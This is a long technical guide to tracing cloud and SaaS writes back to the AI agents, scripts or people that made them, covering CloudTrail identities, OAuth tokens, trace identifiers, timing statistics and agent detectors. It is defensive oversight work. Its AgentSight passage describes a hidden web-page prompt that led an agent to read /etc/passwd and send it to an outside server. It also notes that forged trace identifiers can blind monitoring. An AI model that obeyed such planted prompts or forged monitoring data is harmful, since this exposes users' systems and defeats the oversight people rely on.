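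The weak point is the first source identity value, because AWS doesn't control what the caller enters. A company can fix this with a rule on the role that accepts only an expected value, such as the caller's own username. CloudTrail also doesn't capture the source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of a person who signed in through the company's directory, and employees can't use the AWS web console to switch to a role that requires a source identity.

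A Kubernetes service usually has to set its source identity in a second step, when it uses its first role to assume another. Under Pod Identity, EKS opens the first session, so the service can't set the value itself. Under IRSA, the value has to be inside the token, and standard Kubernetes tokens don't include it. When the service assumes the second role, a rule accepts only "ticket-helper" as the source identity.

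| Value | Who sets it | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Access key ID, session start | AWS | The key ID may be missing |
| Function in `inScopeOf` | AWS | Doesn't give the code version |
| Pod Identity tags | EKS | Whoever deployed the pod chose most of the names |
| Session name from Pod Identity or EC2 | The platform | Pod names may be shortened |
| Session name in a program's own `AssumeRole` request | The program | Could be anything the role's rules allow |
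| Tags from a company's own MCP server | The server's code | Anyone who can change the code can change them |
| Source identity | The caller or the company's sign-in system | Only as reliable as the rule that checks it |
| Client string (`userAgent`) | The client software | Easy to fake |

An analyst should base a trace on the values the platform sets and treat other values only as leads. If a session is named "ticket-service" but the platform issued its key to a different function, the key is better evidence of which workload made the write.

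### An OAuth app acting for a person

Many agents use an OAuth token that a person has approved and never hold an AWS key. The AWS MCP Server has supported OAuth since July 9, 2026, according to Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "OAuth Authentication" Feature of the AWS MCP Server* (2026).

Suppose Ruth connects a coding agent on her laptop to AWS. The agent's software opens AWS's sign-in page in her browser, where she signs in and approves the request. AWS then issues an access token and a refresh token, which the software can use to get new access tokens. In Classmethod's test, the agent's operations ran with the permissions of an IAM role, so the analyst should expect to find a role in the record of the resulting write.

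According to AWS, the CloudTrail records of the approval and the tokens contain the identifier of the sign-in session. If the analyst can get the same identifier, `aws:SignInSessionArn`, for the write, she can trace it as follows:

1. Take the sign-in session from the write.
2. Find the `AuthorizeOAuth2Access` entry with the same session. This shows who approved the application, and the application's client ID and redirect address.
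3. Look at the redirect address. If it points to "localhost", the application was probably running on the person's own computer. A remote address suggests a hosted service.
4. Find the `CreateOAuth2Token` entries to see when AWS issued and renewed the tokens.

The first step may fail because CloudTrail may not log that value for the write. AWS's sample entry for a file read through its MCP server contains neither the sign-in session nor an access key ID. The sample may be shortened, though, and the entry for a write could differ. If the value is missing, the analyst would have to match the principal, the time and the settings of the tool call. That should work if Ruth has approved only one application, but it may not if she has approved two and both were active.

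The client ID doesn't prove which program presented it. AWS lets applications register themselves as public clients, which have no secret to authenticate with, so another program on Ruth's laptop could present the same ID. The company can at least write rules that limit which client IDs and redirect addresses may receive tokens.

Ruth's approval also doesn't establish that she was at her desk when the write happened. She may have approved the application on Monday, and it may have renewed its token and changed a bucket on Thursday night. Classmethod (2026) describes a second mode that needs no one's approval, in which software without a browser exchanges AWS credentials it already has for a short-lived token. In that case the analyst has to trace the original credentials, as she did for the Kubernetes service.

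Other sign-in systems have similar identifiers. Microsoft Entra, the directory behind Microsoft 365, has one for each session and another for each token. Microsoft describes using the session identifier to join sign-in logs to records such as Exchange's audit log. The session identifier covers everything issued from one sign-in, so if Ruth reads her email and approves an agent in the same session, it may appear on both her actions and the agent's. The token identifier should separate them if the agent has its own token.

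IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for company sign-in, can also add a `credentialId` to requests made with a token. *CloudTrail use cases for IAM Identity Center* warns against using that field to link a sign-in event to the user's later actions, because the field's value in sign-in events is for internal use. For requests made on behalf of a user, the `onBehalfOf` field gives the user's ID, which an analyst can look up in the directory.

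### Where the chain breaks

The most common problem is probably a shared account. If the four programs behind "build-bot" also share a token, GitHub's records don't show which one made a given write. In Kubernetes, pods run under a service account called "default" unless their developers choose another, so unrelated programs in a namespace can end up with the same identity. Pod Identity still records which pod received the credentials, but IRSA doesn't.

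The issuing record for a long-lived key is of little use. It may show that a former employee created the key three years ago, but not which programs have it now. The analyst can check which workloads recently read the key from the company's password store and whether the write came from a known machine's address, but neither check rules out a copy of the key in someone's script.

When an agent uses a developer's own credentials, the chain leads to the developer. An agent on Ruth's laptop normally uses the AWS profile she has configured there, and AWS notes that developers often give agents their administrator credentials. The agent's commands and the ones Ruth types can use the same access key from the same address, so an analyst can't distinguish them from the cloud records alone. The analyst also needs the process lineage, the laptop's record of which process started which. If the coding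 agent started the AWS command-line program just before the write, the command probably came through the agent. If Ruth's ordinary terminal started it, she may have typed the command herself.

Vendor-hosted agents may share a network address with the agents of the vendor's other customers, in which case the address shows only which vendor sent the request. The application ID or token can identify the company's own connection, but one connection may serve fifty employees and hundreds of tasks. To trace a write to a particular employee and task, the company needs the vendor's log. Before signing a contract, it should check that the log includes a task identifier, the employee who started the task and the time of each write.

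Agents in a company's own cloud account can hide a user's identity in the same way. In *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?*, Ellin (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to list her storage buckets. CloudTrail records the request under a shared name such as "agentcore-bot", so an analyst can trace it to the agent but not to the user who made it.

### What each remedy adds

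Giving each agent its own identity is the most useful change and often the one that takes the least effort. If Ruth's service had its own GitHub account, Jira account and AWS role, those systems would record all its writes under its own identity. For an agent on a laptop, the developer can set up a separate AWS profile and role, but this helps only while the agent uses them. An agent that can run shell commands may also be able to use the developer's other profiles, so the company should keep administrator credentials out of its reach.

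Short-lived credentials have a recent issuing record and leave less time for copies to spread, so a key that AWS issued to one pod an hour ago has few possible holders. But these credentials don't distinguish between two programs that share an account, and the company may not be able to revoke them before they expire. Datadog Security Labs notes that Kubernetes has no direct way to revoke a service account token. Someone has to delete the service account, pod or other object that the token depends on.

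SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying workloads, extends this approach to software outside a single cloud. It gives each workload a name such as `spiffe://company.example/support/ticket-helper`. In the usual setup, a process can't choose its own name. A local service on the machine checks facts about the process, such as its service account or container image, and then issues it a short-lived certificate or token. If Ruth's service used that identity both at the company's model gateway and to obtain its AWS role, the analyst would see the same name on the model call and on the record of issuing the AWS credentials used for the write. But if the company's rules give one name to everything in the "support" namespace, that name is effectively another shared account, and the analyst can't tell from it which workload made the write.

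None of these measures shows which person an agent was acting for. OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, has a field for this, called `act` (for "actor"). A token for Ruth's service could contain:

`{"sub": "ruth@company.example", "act": {"sub": "ticket-helper"}}`

Here `sub` is the person whose access the service is using, and `act` is the software using it. If the service hands the task to a second agent, the new token can list the second agent in the outer `act` and the first in an `act` nested inside it. A token without `act` might name only Ruth, which leads to the same misleading records as her Jira token. `act` helps an investigation only if the system that receives the token logs it, so a company should check whether each product does.

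AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* describes sessions in which CloudTrail logs the user's ID with every action the role takes. An agent that serves fifty people could open one such session for each person, and an analyst could then identify both the agent's role and the user from a single log entry.

Ellin, who works for Teleport, proposes passing a signed token from the user's login through the agent to the tool that calls AWS. Teleport sells the system that issues the token. The proposal would improve a customer's records of who asked for what. Ellin also claims that CloudTrail will attribute the final request to the user, but the code in his post doesn't show how. It passes the user's name to the tool as an ordinary parameter, and CloudTrail would still record the tool's own role unless the tool also opened a session with the user's identity attached. The customer would also have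 to block direct calls to the tool, since a direct caller could enter any name.

Identity providers now offer accounts designed for agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for example, gives an agent a directory entry separate from those for employees and ordinary applications, and lets a company assign a person responsible for it. This helps most with the last step of the trace, finding the owner, which can take longer than finding the service itself when the service is two years old. But someone has to register the agent and make it use the new identity. Ruth did neither, so the company would also need to stop its systems from accepting her personal token from a cloud function.

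## Linking a model call to the write that followed it

Suppose the analyst has traced the bucket change to Ruth's function and found five calls from its API key in the provider's usage records. She still has to work out which call, if any, led to which write. The table lists six ways to join the two records, starting with the one least likely to produce a wrong match.

| Method | What the analyst matches | Main weakness |
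|---|---|---|
| Shared trace identifier | The same random value in both records | Business systems rarely log it |
| Tool-call record | An action in the model's reply, and the agent's log of carrying it out | The agent's own software writes the log |
| Content | Distinctive text or settings from the reply that reappear in the write | Needs stored replies; short values match by accident |
| Process lineage | The agent's process and the command that made the write | Agents also run commands that were in no reply |
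| Shared workload | One function, container or laptop behind both records | One workload can do several unrelated jobs |
| Time alone | A call shortly before the write | A busy workload matches almost everything |

Matching records by trace identifier almost never links the wrong ones, but the analyst usually also needs a tool-call record or matching content to show that the model's reply led to the write.

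### How a trace identifier travels

Developers use tracing to follow one request through several programs. The first program creates a random identifier and sends it along with its requests, and each program that takes part records the identifier and passes it on. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the main standards body for the web, defines the header that carries it, `traceparent`. An example is:

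`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The `00` is the version. The next 32 characters are the trace-id, which stays the same for the whole task. The 16 characters after that identify the operation that sent this request, so they change at every step. The final `01` means the sender may have recorded its part of the trace. Two tasks will practically never share a random trace-id of this length.

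Tracing software stores each operation as a span, a record with a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that caused it. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source tracing project, has defined common names for spans from AI software. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the name of a model-call span is the operation, such as `chat`, followed by the model's name. Axiom, a log storage company, gives the name of a tool-call span as `execute_tool` followed by the tool's name.

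If Ruth had added tracing to her service, the bucket change would have left these spans, all with one trace-id:

1. A span for the whole task, which begins when the service reads the ticket.
2. A `chat` span for the model call whose reply selects the tool `set_bucket_policy`.
3. An `execute_tool set_bucket_policy` span, during which Boto3 sends the request to AWS.
4. Another `chat` span, in which the service reports the result to the model.

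The analyst could then go from the model call to the tool with one search. The field names will probably vary, though, because the conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by August 21. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each of five recent versions. One version replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name would miss software that uses the new one.

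Claude Code has a tracing feature, which Anthropic says is in beta and off by default. When it is on, each user prompt starts a new root span, and the model calls and tool runs that follow are its children. Claude Code also passes the trace identifier to the shell commands it runs, in an environment variable called `TRACEPARENT`, and to MCP servers it contacts over HTTP. A command can add its own spans to the trace only if its developer wrote it to read that variable.

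The trace can also begin before the agent starts. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* describes how an application that launches the agent through Anthropic's development kit passes its trace to the agent. If a company's ticketing integration starts an agent for each new ticket, the agent's work then appears inside the trace for that ticket. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* describes a similar option for agents that developers build on Copilot, but says most users don't need it.

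### Where the identifier stops

A trace usually covers only the company's own software. The documented fields in CloudTrail and in the Jira, Slack and GitHub audit logs don't appear to include a trace-id, so the analyst can't search those logs by trace-id even if the agent sent one. W3C tells tracing tools to pass the header on, but it also lets an outside service start a new trace at its boundary to keep others from connecting its requests. The service's records will then contain a different trace-id from the customer's.

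Claude Code sends the trace header when it connects directly to Anthropic's API, but not when it reaches a model through another provider. By default, it also stops sending the header if the company sets a custom address for model calls, as it would for a gateway. The same setting controls the identifiers that go to shell commands and MCP servers. A company that sets up a gateway to improve its logs could lose its trace links without noticing. It can restore them by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1`.

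A developer can make up for the missing trace-id by saving an identifier that the business system returns. AWS returns a request ID with each response, and CloudTrail logs the same ID as `requestID`. Slack returns the timestamp that identifies a new message, and GitHub returns the number of a new pull request. If Ruth's service stored these values in its tool spans, the analyst could look up each write exactly. This takes a few lines of code and needs no help from the vendor. Claude Code already does something similar if a company turns on logging of tool details, since the event for a successful `git commit` then includes the commit's hash.

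Traces can also have gaps inside the company. Many companies save storage by recording only some traces, and W3C gives one in 100 as an example. At that rate, the spans for a particular bucket change would almost certainly be missing. A company should record every trace from agents that can make writes. Even then, it may lose the last few seconds of a trace, because Claude Code sends spans in batches, every five seconds by default, and any unsent spans are lost if the process is killed.

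The sender chooses the trace-id, so an intruder can copy one from another task. W3C warns that an attacker could forge matching identifiers to make monitoring data useless. The analyst can rely on a trace-id that passed only between the company's own programs but should confirm one that came from outside.

### Tool calls and matching content

When a model calls a tool, its reply normally contains the tool's name, the arguments and an ID for the call. In an OpenTelemetry example, a call to `get_weather` has an ID that begins with `call_`. The agent's software runs the tool and returns the result to the model under the same ID. If the company has stored both the model's reply and the software's log, an analyst can match them by ID instead of comparing times.

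Claude Code logs this value as `tool_use_id` on each tool result. The event that holds the text of the model's reply leaves out tool calls. The event for the tool result includes the settings only if the company turns this on, and Claude Code then truncates any value longer than 512 characters. Many bucket policies are longer, so the analyst might have only the beginning of the one she wants to compare. The company can store complete requests and replies instead, but these contain the whole conversation and raise the same privacy problems as any store of prompts.

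Without a tool-call record, an investigator can check whether the write contains content from the model's reply. The more unusual the matching content, the stronger the evidence. If a reply contains the priority "High" and someone sets a ticket to "High" a minute later, the match is weak evidence because people make that edit all day. A 40-line policy that matches the reply line for line is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The investigator should ignore anything that was already in the prompt. For example, if a customer's complaint appears in both the model's reply and a chat message, a colleague may have pasted it from the ticket.

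An analyst could find distinctive content automatically by keeping only the strings that occur in exactly one reply and one write. This adapts a method from *Detecting Stepping Stones* (2000), in which Zhang and Paxson looked for intruders who hide by logging in to one computer and from there to another. They wanted to find pairs of connections that carried the same session. To get a set of known pairs, they kept only the lines of text that appeared exactly twice in all the traffic, then looked for two connections that shared at least five of those lines.

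This method will miss some real pairs. On traffic from the University of California, Berkeley, it found 47, and a method based on timing found another 32 that inspection confirmed. In some of those sessions, people were using a chat program whose cursor movements broke up the text. Business systems also change text, for example when Slack converts a message's formatting, so the analyst should put both versions into a common format before comparing them.

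### What AgentSight records on the machine

Process lineage can tie a command to the agent that started it, but the model may not have chosen that command. Developers can configure an agent to run fixed commands, such as a code formatter after every edit. Lineage also misses work that an agent hands to a program that is already running, because that program's processes aren't descendants of the agent.

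Some tools don't run on the laptop. Li and colleagues observed that Claude Code's web searches run on the model's servers, so the laptop has no separate connection to a search site. If a provider's servers ran a tool that made a write, the laptop would presumably have no process or connection for that write either.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combined lineage with the content and timing of model calls. Their tool uses eBPF, a feature of Linux that lets an administrator run small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It collects two streams of events:

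- Model traffic. AgentSight attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt data in libraries such as OpenSSL. It copies prompts before encryption and replies after decryption, and reassembles replies that arrive in pieces.
- System activity. Another program records when processes start, open files or make network connections. It follows the agent's child processes and discards events from everything else on the machine.

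AgentSight then uses three signals to link a reply to an action. It checks that the action came from the agent's process or one of its descendants, that it happened within a short window (100 to 500 milliseconds) after the reply, and that its details, such as a filename, address or command, match something in the reply. It sends the resulting sequence of linked events to another language model, which assesses whether the behaviour is suspicious and explains why.

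Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on a Linux server. They ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

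The average is 2.9%, which is low enough for most servers. The figures are rough, though, because a model's response time varies from run to run and three runs are too few to average that out. The difference for writing code was only 1.1 seconds.

The paper also has three case studies. In the first, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt told the agent to read the system's password file, `/etc/passwd`, and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence and reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified it as an attack with high confidence. In the second case, AgentSight found an agent repeatedly calling a search tool with the same wrong settings. In the third, six agents worked on the same code, and the 3,153 events showed that they were delaying one another, partly by trying to use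 the same files.

These cases show that the method can produce a useful account of what an agent did, but not how often it links the wrong reply to an action. Zheng and colleagues report no false-match rate, and their claim that the three signals together "definitively establish causal relationships" is stronger than their evidence supports. Measuring the rate would require a set of actions with known causes, including some that the agent's process took without a request in any reply.

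AgentSight also can't replace the business system's log. In the paper's design, a remote write such as the bucket change appears on the machine as a command and an outgoing connection. AgentSight might capture the request itself if the command used a library that the tool monitors. The analyst would still need CloudTrail to confirm that AWS accepted the change and to find the principal recorded for it.

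According to its current documentation, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight* needs Linux and administrator rights to capture traffic this way. The method doesn't work for the code editor Cursor. On Windows and macOS, the tool relies on the agents' own session files, which are useful but not independent of the software under investigation. Like other endpoint sensors, *AgentSight* also can't observe Ruth's function.

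### The chance of an accidental match

The analyst may therefore have only a shared workload and two lists of times for Ruth's function. She can still estimate how many matches would occur by chance.

Suppose a workload makes model calls at random moments, at an average rate λ, and she looks for a call in a window of length w before each write. She can divide the window into n short slices. The chance of a call in any one slice is about λw/n, so the chance that every slice is empty is (1 − λw/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λw). The chance of at least one accidental match is therefore:

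p = 1 − e^(−λw)

Suppose the workload made 40 writes, and 31 of them had a model call in the preceding 10 seconds. What this shows depends on how often the workload calls a model:

| Call rate | λw | Chance of a match for one write | Accidental matches expected in 40 writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 an hour | 0.017 | 1.7% | 0.7 |
| 6 a minute | 1 | 63% | 25 |

At 6 calls an hour, 31 matches would be very strong evidence that the calls and writes are connected, because the chance of getting even five by accident is less than one in 1,000. At 6 calls a minute, 31 is only six more than expected, and a workload with no connection between its calls and writes would produce at least that many about 4% of the time. If the analyst tested 25 such workloads, she should expect one to look this suspicious by chance.

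Even in a strong case, she shouldn't assume that every matched write is linked to a call. If a share f of the writes are linked and always fall within the window, and an unlinked write has a chance p of matching, the expected share of matches is f + (1 − f)p. With 31 matches out of 40 and 6 calls an hour, f is 77%, or about 31 writes. At 6 calls a minute, f is 39%. With only 40 writes, the true share in that second case could be anything from zero to roughly 70%.

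An agent normally reports the result of each action to the model, so she can also require a call in the 10 seconds after the write. At 6 calls a minute, the chance of accidental matches both before and after a write is 63% × 63%, or 40%, and the expected number of accidental links falls from 25 to 16. This requirement would miss some real links, for example when a reply contains several actions and the agent reports all their results together.

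### Why bursts and working hours break the formula

The formula assumes that calls are equally likely at any time of day, but most agents work in bursts, and many are active only when employees or customers are.

A service that makes 144 calls a day averages 6 an hour, but if it makes them all during an eight-hour working day, the rate in those hours is 18 an hour. Each write in those hours then has a 4.9% chance of an accidental match, so the analyst should expect 2 accidental matches in 40 writes rather than 0.7.

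Bursts have a much larger effect. Suppose the service makes the same 144 calls in one 24-minute run each evening, at 6 a minute, and all its writes happen during those runs. The daily average is still 6 calls an hour, but the expected number of matches by chance is 25. An analyst who used the average would treat 31 matches as overwhelming evidence when they are barely above chance.

Regular timing can also produce false matches. If calls come exactly 10 seconds apart, every write during the run has a call in the preceding 10 seconds, whatever caused the write. Zhang and Paxson found a similar problem with two sessions that each sent data about once a second. The sessions sometimes drifted into sync, and an early version of their program reported them as a pair.

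### Shifting one record in time

The analyst can avoid these assumptions by using the real records to measure how many accidental matches to expect:

1. Count the writes that have a model call in the window before them.
2. Add the same amount, say seven minutes, to the time of every call, and count again.
3. Repeat this with many different shifts.
4. Compare the first count with the counts from the shifted records.

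Shifting one record in time breaks any real link between a call and a write but keeps the bursts in each record as they were. The shift has to be longer than the window and the usual delay, or some real links will remain. It also should not be a multiple of the interval between a job's runs. If a job runs every 15 minutes, a 15-minute shift would line up the calls from one run with the writes from the next.

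The length of the shift affects what the comparison shows. These are made-up results for a service with 40 writes:

| Shift | Writes with a call in the preceding 10 seconds |
|---|---|
| None | 31 |
| 1 to 5 minutes, on average | 24 |
| Whole weeks, on average | 3 |

Shifting the calls by whole weeks keeps them within working hours but moves them to different tasks. The count drops from 31 to 3, so the calls and writes happen on the same occasions far more often than a shared working day would explain. Shifting the calls by a few minutes leaves most of them within the same burst of activity, and the count is still 24. The writes are therefore only slightly more likely to follow a call closely than to fall anywhere else in the burst. The analyst could say that the service calls a model and makes writes during the same tasks, but she couldn't match a particular call to a particular write.

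If she tries 99 well-separated shifts and none gives 31 or more matches, the chance of getting that many without a link is roughly one in 100.

A strong result still doesn't show that the replies led to the writes. If each new ticket triggers both a fixed script and an unrelated model call, the script's write and the call will always be seconds apart, and the analyst can't use time shifts to discover that one didn't cause the other. If she knows of the calls only from encrypted traffic, she also has to rule out a behavioural twin, a program that has an agent's timing but connects to some other kind of service.

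Zhang and Paxson suggest delaying one connection and checking whether the delay appears in the other, though they didn't use this method themselves. If the service is still running and its owner agrees, a company with a gateway could try this by holding back the model's replies to the service by 20 seconds. If the writes also come 20 seconds later, the service is waiting for the reply before it acts. If their timing doesn't change, the reply probably doesn't trigger them. Neither result shows whether the service uses the reply's content.

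### Choosing the window

A time window that is too short misses real links, and one that is too long includes many accidental ones. The best way to choose the window is to measure the delay between call and write in cases where the analyst already knows which call led to the write, such as test tasks or writes that a trace identifier has linked to a call. She could then set the window to the delay that covers 95% of those cases. Four things commonly make the delay longer than she would expect.

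CloudTrail records when a request finished, while a gateway may log when a model call started. If the model took 40 seconds to reply, the write will appear to come more than 40 seconds after the call. Measuring from the end of the reply, if the log includes it, removes the model's reply time from the gap.

The clocks may also disagree. If the gateway's clock is three seconds fast, a write that closely follows a reply can appear to come before it. The analyst can easily find a constant error and correct for it, because it shifts the delay in every known link by about the same amount. If the error varies, the window has to start slightly before the reply. Zhang and Paxson avoided the problem by recording all their traffic at one point, which an analyst with logs from two companies can't do.

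Sometimes a person has to approve an action first. If that person takes eight seconds to click "allow", the action falls well outside AgentSight's 500-millisecond window. Claude Code's traces record the wait for permission as a separate span, so the analyst can measure from the end of that span.

Queues can cause the longest delays. Suppose a service puts its ticket edits in a queue that another program empties every five minutes. The window then has to be at least five minutes long, and at 6 calls an hour the chance of an accidental match for each write rises from 1.7% to 39%, or about 16 accidental matches in 40 writes. The analyst would do better to find when the service submitted each edit from the queue's records, and then use a short window from the model call to that time.

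Zhang and Paxson's program looked for pairs of connections that became active at almost the same moment after at least half a second of silence. To measure how much the window matters, they varied it and the number of times in a row this had to happen. The table gives the number of false pairs in five and a half hours of traffic from Berkeley, with 7,319 connections.

| Window | One coincidence | Two in a row | Four in a row |
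|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 162 | 5 | 0 |
| 40 ms | 683 | 19 | 0 |
| 80 ms | 2,486 | 134 | 0 |
| 120 ms | 5,633 | 431 | 12 |
| 160 ms | 10,131 | 995 | 28 |

The program missed none of the known pairs at any of these settings, but it began to miss one or two when Zhang and Paxson required eight coincidences in a row. When one coincidence was enough, making the window eight times longer multiplied the false pairs by more than 60. Requiring four in a row removed nearly all of them. An analyst should therefore prefer a pattern that repeats over many tasks to a single close match.

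The study is the clearest forerunner of this kind of matching. In a day's traffic from another site, its final program found 21 of 23 known pairs among 3,831 connections, with no false alarms. An analyst shouldn't expect the same accuracy with agents, because the program relied on the long, irregular pauses in people's typing, and a single login session can give the program many chances to find a match. An agent's pauses are often short, and it may make only a few writes.

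Ruth's service made four writes. Suppose each had a model call in the preceding 10 seconds, and the service was making about 6 calls a minute at the time. Any one write would then have about a 63% chance of matching a call by accident. If the four are treated as independent, the chance that all of them would match by accident is 0.63⁴, or about 16%. That is too high to support a finding, so the analyst should look for a stored reply that contains the new bucket policy before relying on the timing.

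## Telling an autonomous agent from a script or an assisted person

If the analyst finds the stored reply that contains the new bucket policy, she can say that a model's reply led to the write, but not how much Ruth was involved. The service may have acted alone on a customer's ticket, Ruth may have read the reply and clicked a button, or she may have asked a chatbot for a policy and pasted it in herself. If the company stored no replies, the analyst may have to decide from behaviour alone whether an agent or an ordinary script made the change.

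### Six signs and what else produces them

An agent's loop of model calls and actions can leave several signs in the logs, but ordinary software and people can leave the same ones.

| Sign | Ordinary software that produces it | Human behaviour that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cycles of read, model call and write | A script that asks a model to categorise each new ticket | An employee working through a queue with a chatbot open |
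| A new model call after each result | A job that sends every finished build to a model for a summary | Someone pasting each error message into a chatbot |
| Retries with changed arguments | A program that requests the next page of results or tries another region | Someone correcting a typing mistake |
| Varied action sequences under one principal | Several programs that share an account | An administrator dealing with the day's problems |
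| Writes to several systems within seconds | An integration that updates a ticket and posts to chat when code is merged | One click that starts such an integration |
| No interactive session or approval | Scheduled jobs and most other software | Someone who agreed to the change in a meeting |

A script that uses a model to categorise tickets also reads, calls the model and writes, so that cycle alone doesn't identify an agent. The model's reply determines the value the script writes, but the script's author fixed the steps, so the script isn't an agent. An analyst can tell the two apart by checking whether the replies select the action. If some replies lead to a ticket edit and others to a pull request or no action, the software is probably an agent.

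A rule that requires a new model call after each action's result would miss agents that carry out several actions from one model reply. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one design that can run those actions in parallel unless they need the same file, terminal or browser.

When a request is retried, the analyst should look at what changed between attempts. A program requesting the next page changes one field in a predictable way, while an agent can read an error message and try something different. *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* (Morin, 2026) describes an extortion attack, JadePuffer, in which 15 lines of corrected code followed a failed login within 31 seconds. A script could do that only if its author had foreseen the error. A person with a chatbot could perhaps manage it, though 31 seconds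 would be quick. Identical retries don't rule out an agent, because agents can get stuck in loops that keep triggering model and tool calls (*When Agents Do Not Stop*, 2026).

The analyst has to separate the programs behind the account, for example by token, before she uses varied sequences of actions as evidence of an agent. She can then compare what one program does after the same kind of trigger. A script with three yes-or-no choices and no loops can follow at most eight (2³) paths, so it could not have produced 30 different sequences from 50 tickets. A more complicated script or a person could have produced them.

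Speed helps to separate software from people, but not agents from scripts. An agent usually has to wait for the model between steps, so three writes within a second are more likely to come from a script or from a single model reply that specified all three. LimaCharlie, a security vendor, argues that agents behave differently from both people, who take minutes over a task, and scripts, which take seconds. But *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a study of agents on the web, says it is unclear whether agents show patterns distinct from those of people and traditional bots, and notes that scripts can also use tools built for agents, such as MCP.

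The lack of an interactive session is the weakest of the six signs. Sysdig, a cloud security company, reported in 2026 that human users account for 2.8% of managed identities in cloud environments. Most of the others presumably never have an interactive session, whether or not they use a model.

### Behavioural twins

Adding more signs may not help if the same ordinary program produces all of them. Canale and Soulis put this as a short argument. They divide what an observer can learn about a running program p into two parts:

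x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

The first part, β, is behaviour, such as which processes the program starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections. The second, ι, is identity, which is any text that names a product or service, such as a publisher, package or host name. Generic names such as `python.exe` count as behaviour because many unrelated programs run under them.

Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector that uses only behaviour must give both the same answer. If a is an agent and b isn't, the detector either misses a or falsely flags b.

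A script that behaves exactly like an agent is easy to build. Canale and Soulis start with an agent that regularly contacts a model service and passes commands to a shell. If its developer replaces the model service with an index of software packages, the agent becomes an ordinary automation script that behaves in exactly the same way. Real scripts rarely match an agent exactly, but on a developer's computer many come close. Installing a package, for instance, involves an encrypted connection and a series of shell commands.

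The argument applies only to features that the twins share. A detector that measured other details, such as whether the next command starts as soon as the model's reply ends, might separate real agents from real automation. Canale and Soulis accept that their argument doesn't rule this out. They tested only rules based on the structure of processes and connections, and they leave finer timing to future work. The studies of encrypted traffic described earlier don't answer the question, because none compared agents with ordinary scripts.

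*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about timing. The researchers expected agents to pause while the model replied and then act in a quick burst. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which the model Claude operated a browser through Playwright, a browser automation library. When detectors could answer only "human" or "bot", three of the four types tested labelled between 30.0% and 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. With "agent" as a third answer, the detectors classified the agents without error in all 30 runs.

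The rate of mouse events and how often the pointer jumped straight to a click were enough to find every agent, even without the pauses. Playwright doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does, and Choudhary and colleagues attribute the signal to the automation, not to the model's reasoning.

An ordinary Playwright script should lack the same mouse movements. The study can't show whether its detector would separate that script from an agent, because the researchers generated their bot data from statistical distributions instead of recording real scripts. The tasks also differed, since the people solved CAPTCHA puzzles while the agents filled in forms and read web pages. A company that runs its own web application and can record mouse events could still use the result to show that software was operating an employee's browser. Products such as Jira and Slack generally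 don't give customers that data.

### The Agent Detector test

Canale and Soulis also measured how much difference identity makes. Their program, Agent Detector, looks for processes connected to a known model service and checks whether they run a shell. It then adds evidence from configuration files, installed software and other records on the computer.

They tested it on one Windows laptop with 24 small test programs, which fell into three groups:

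- 12 synthetic agents written in Python, Node.js and PowerShell
- 3 AI components that aren't agents by themselves: a process that loads a library for running models, an MCP server, and a program that calls a model but has no tools
- 9 benign workloads, made up of three behavioural twins, five ordinary developer tasks and a loop of Git commands

Each program ran for eight seconds before a 24-second observation period, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. Canale and Soulis repeated the whole test five times.

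The comparison included a detector based on product names and two behavioural rules. One rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and a shell among its child or grandchild processes. The other flagged any program, interpreter or not, that met the same two conditions. The table counts a program as flagged if it was flagged in most of the five runs.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Twins flagged, of 3 | Other benign workloads flagged, of 6 |
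|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule for interpreters | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Behavioural rule for any program | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as expected from the argument. They also flagged a routine package installation. Among the laptop's everyday software, the broader rule flagged a real coding agent, but also the code editor and Windows Explorer. Agent Detector found all three AI components in every run and flagged none of the benign workloads.

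Agent Detector's perfect score includes two agents that it detected in only three of five runs. When Canale and Soulis repeated the test with administrator rights, it missed one of those two in every run, which lowered the score to 11 of 12. The test was also small. If these agents were a random sample, detecting 12 of 12 would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, and no false alarms in nine workloads with a false-alarm rate as high as about 34%.

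Canale and Soulis also changed two of the detector's rules after seeing the results. An early version flagged the loop of Git commands because the loop had inherited a setting that pointed to a model service, so they changed the rule to require an actual connection. The next version missed all four agents whose providers sit behind a shared content delivery network. They first blamed a lack of administrator rights, but the cause was how the detector looked up names in the DNS cache. They report both changes and say that the five test programs involved are no longer a fair test. The other eight agents and eight benign workloads didn't prompt a correction.

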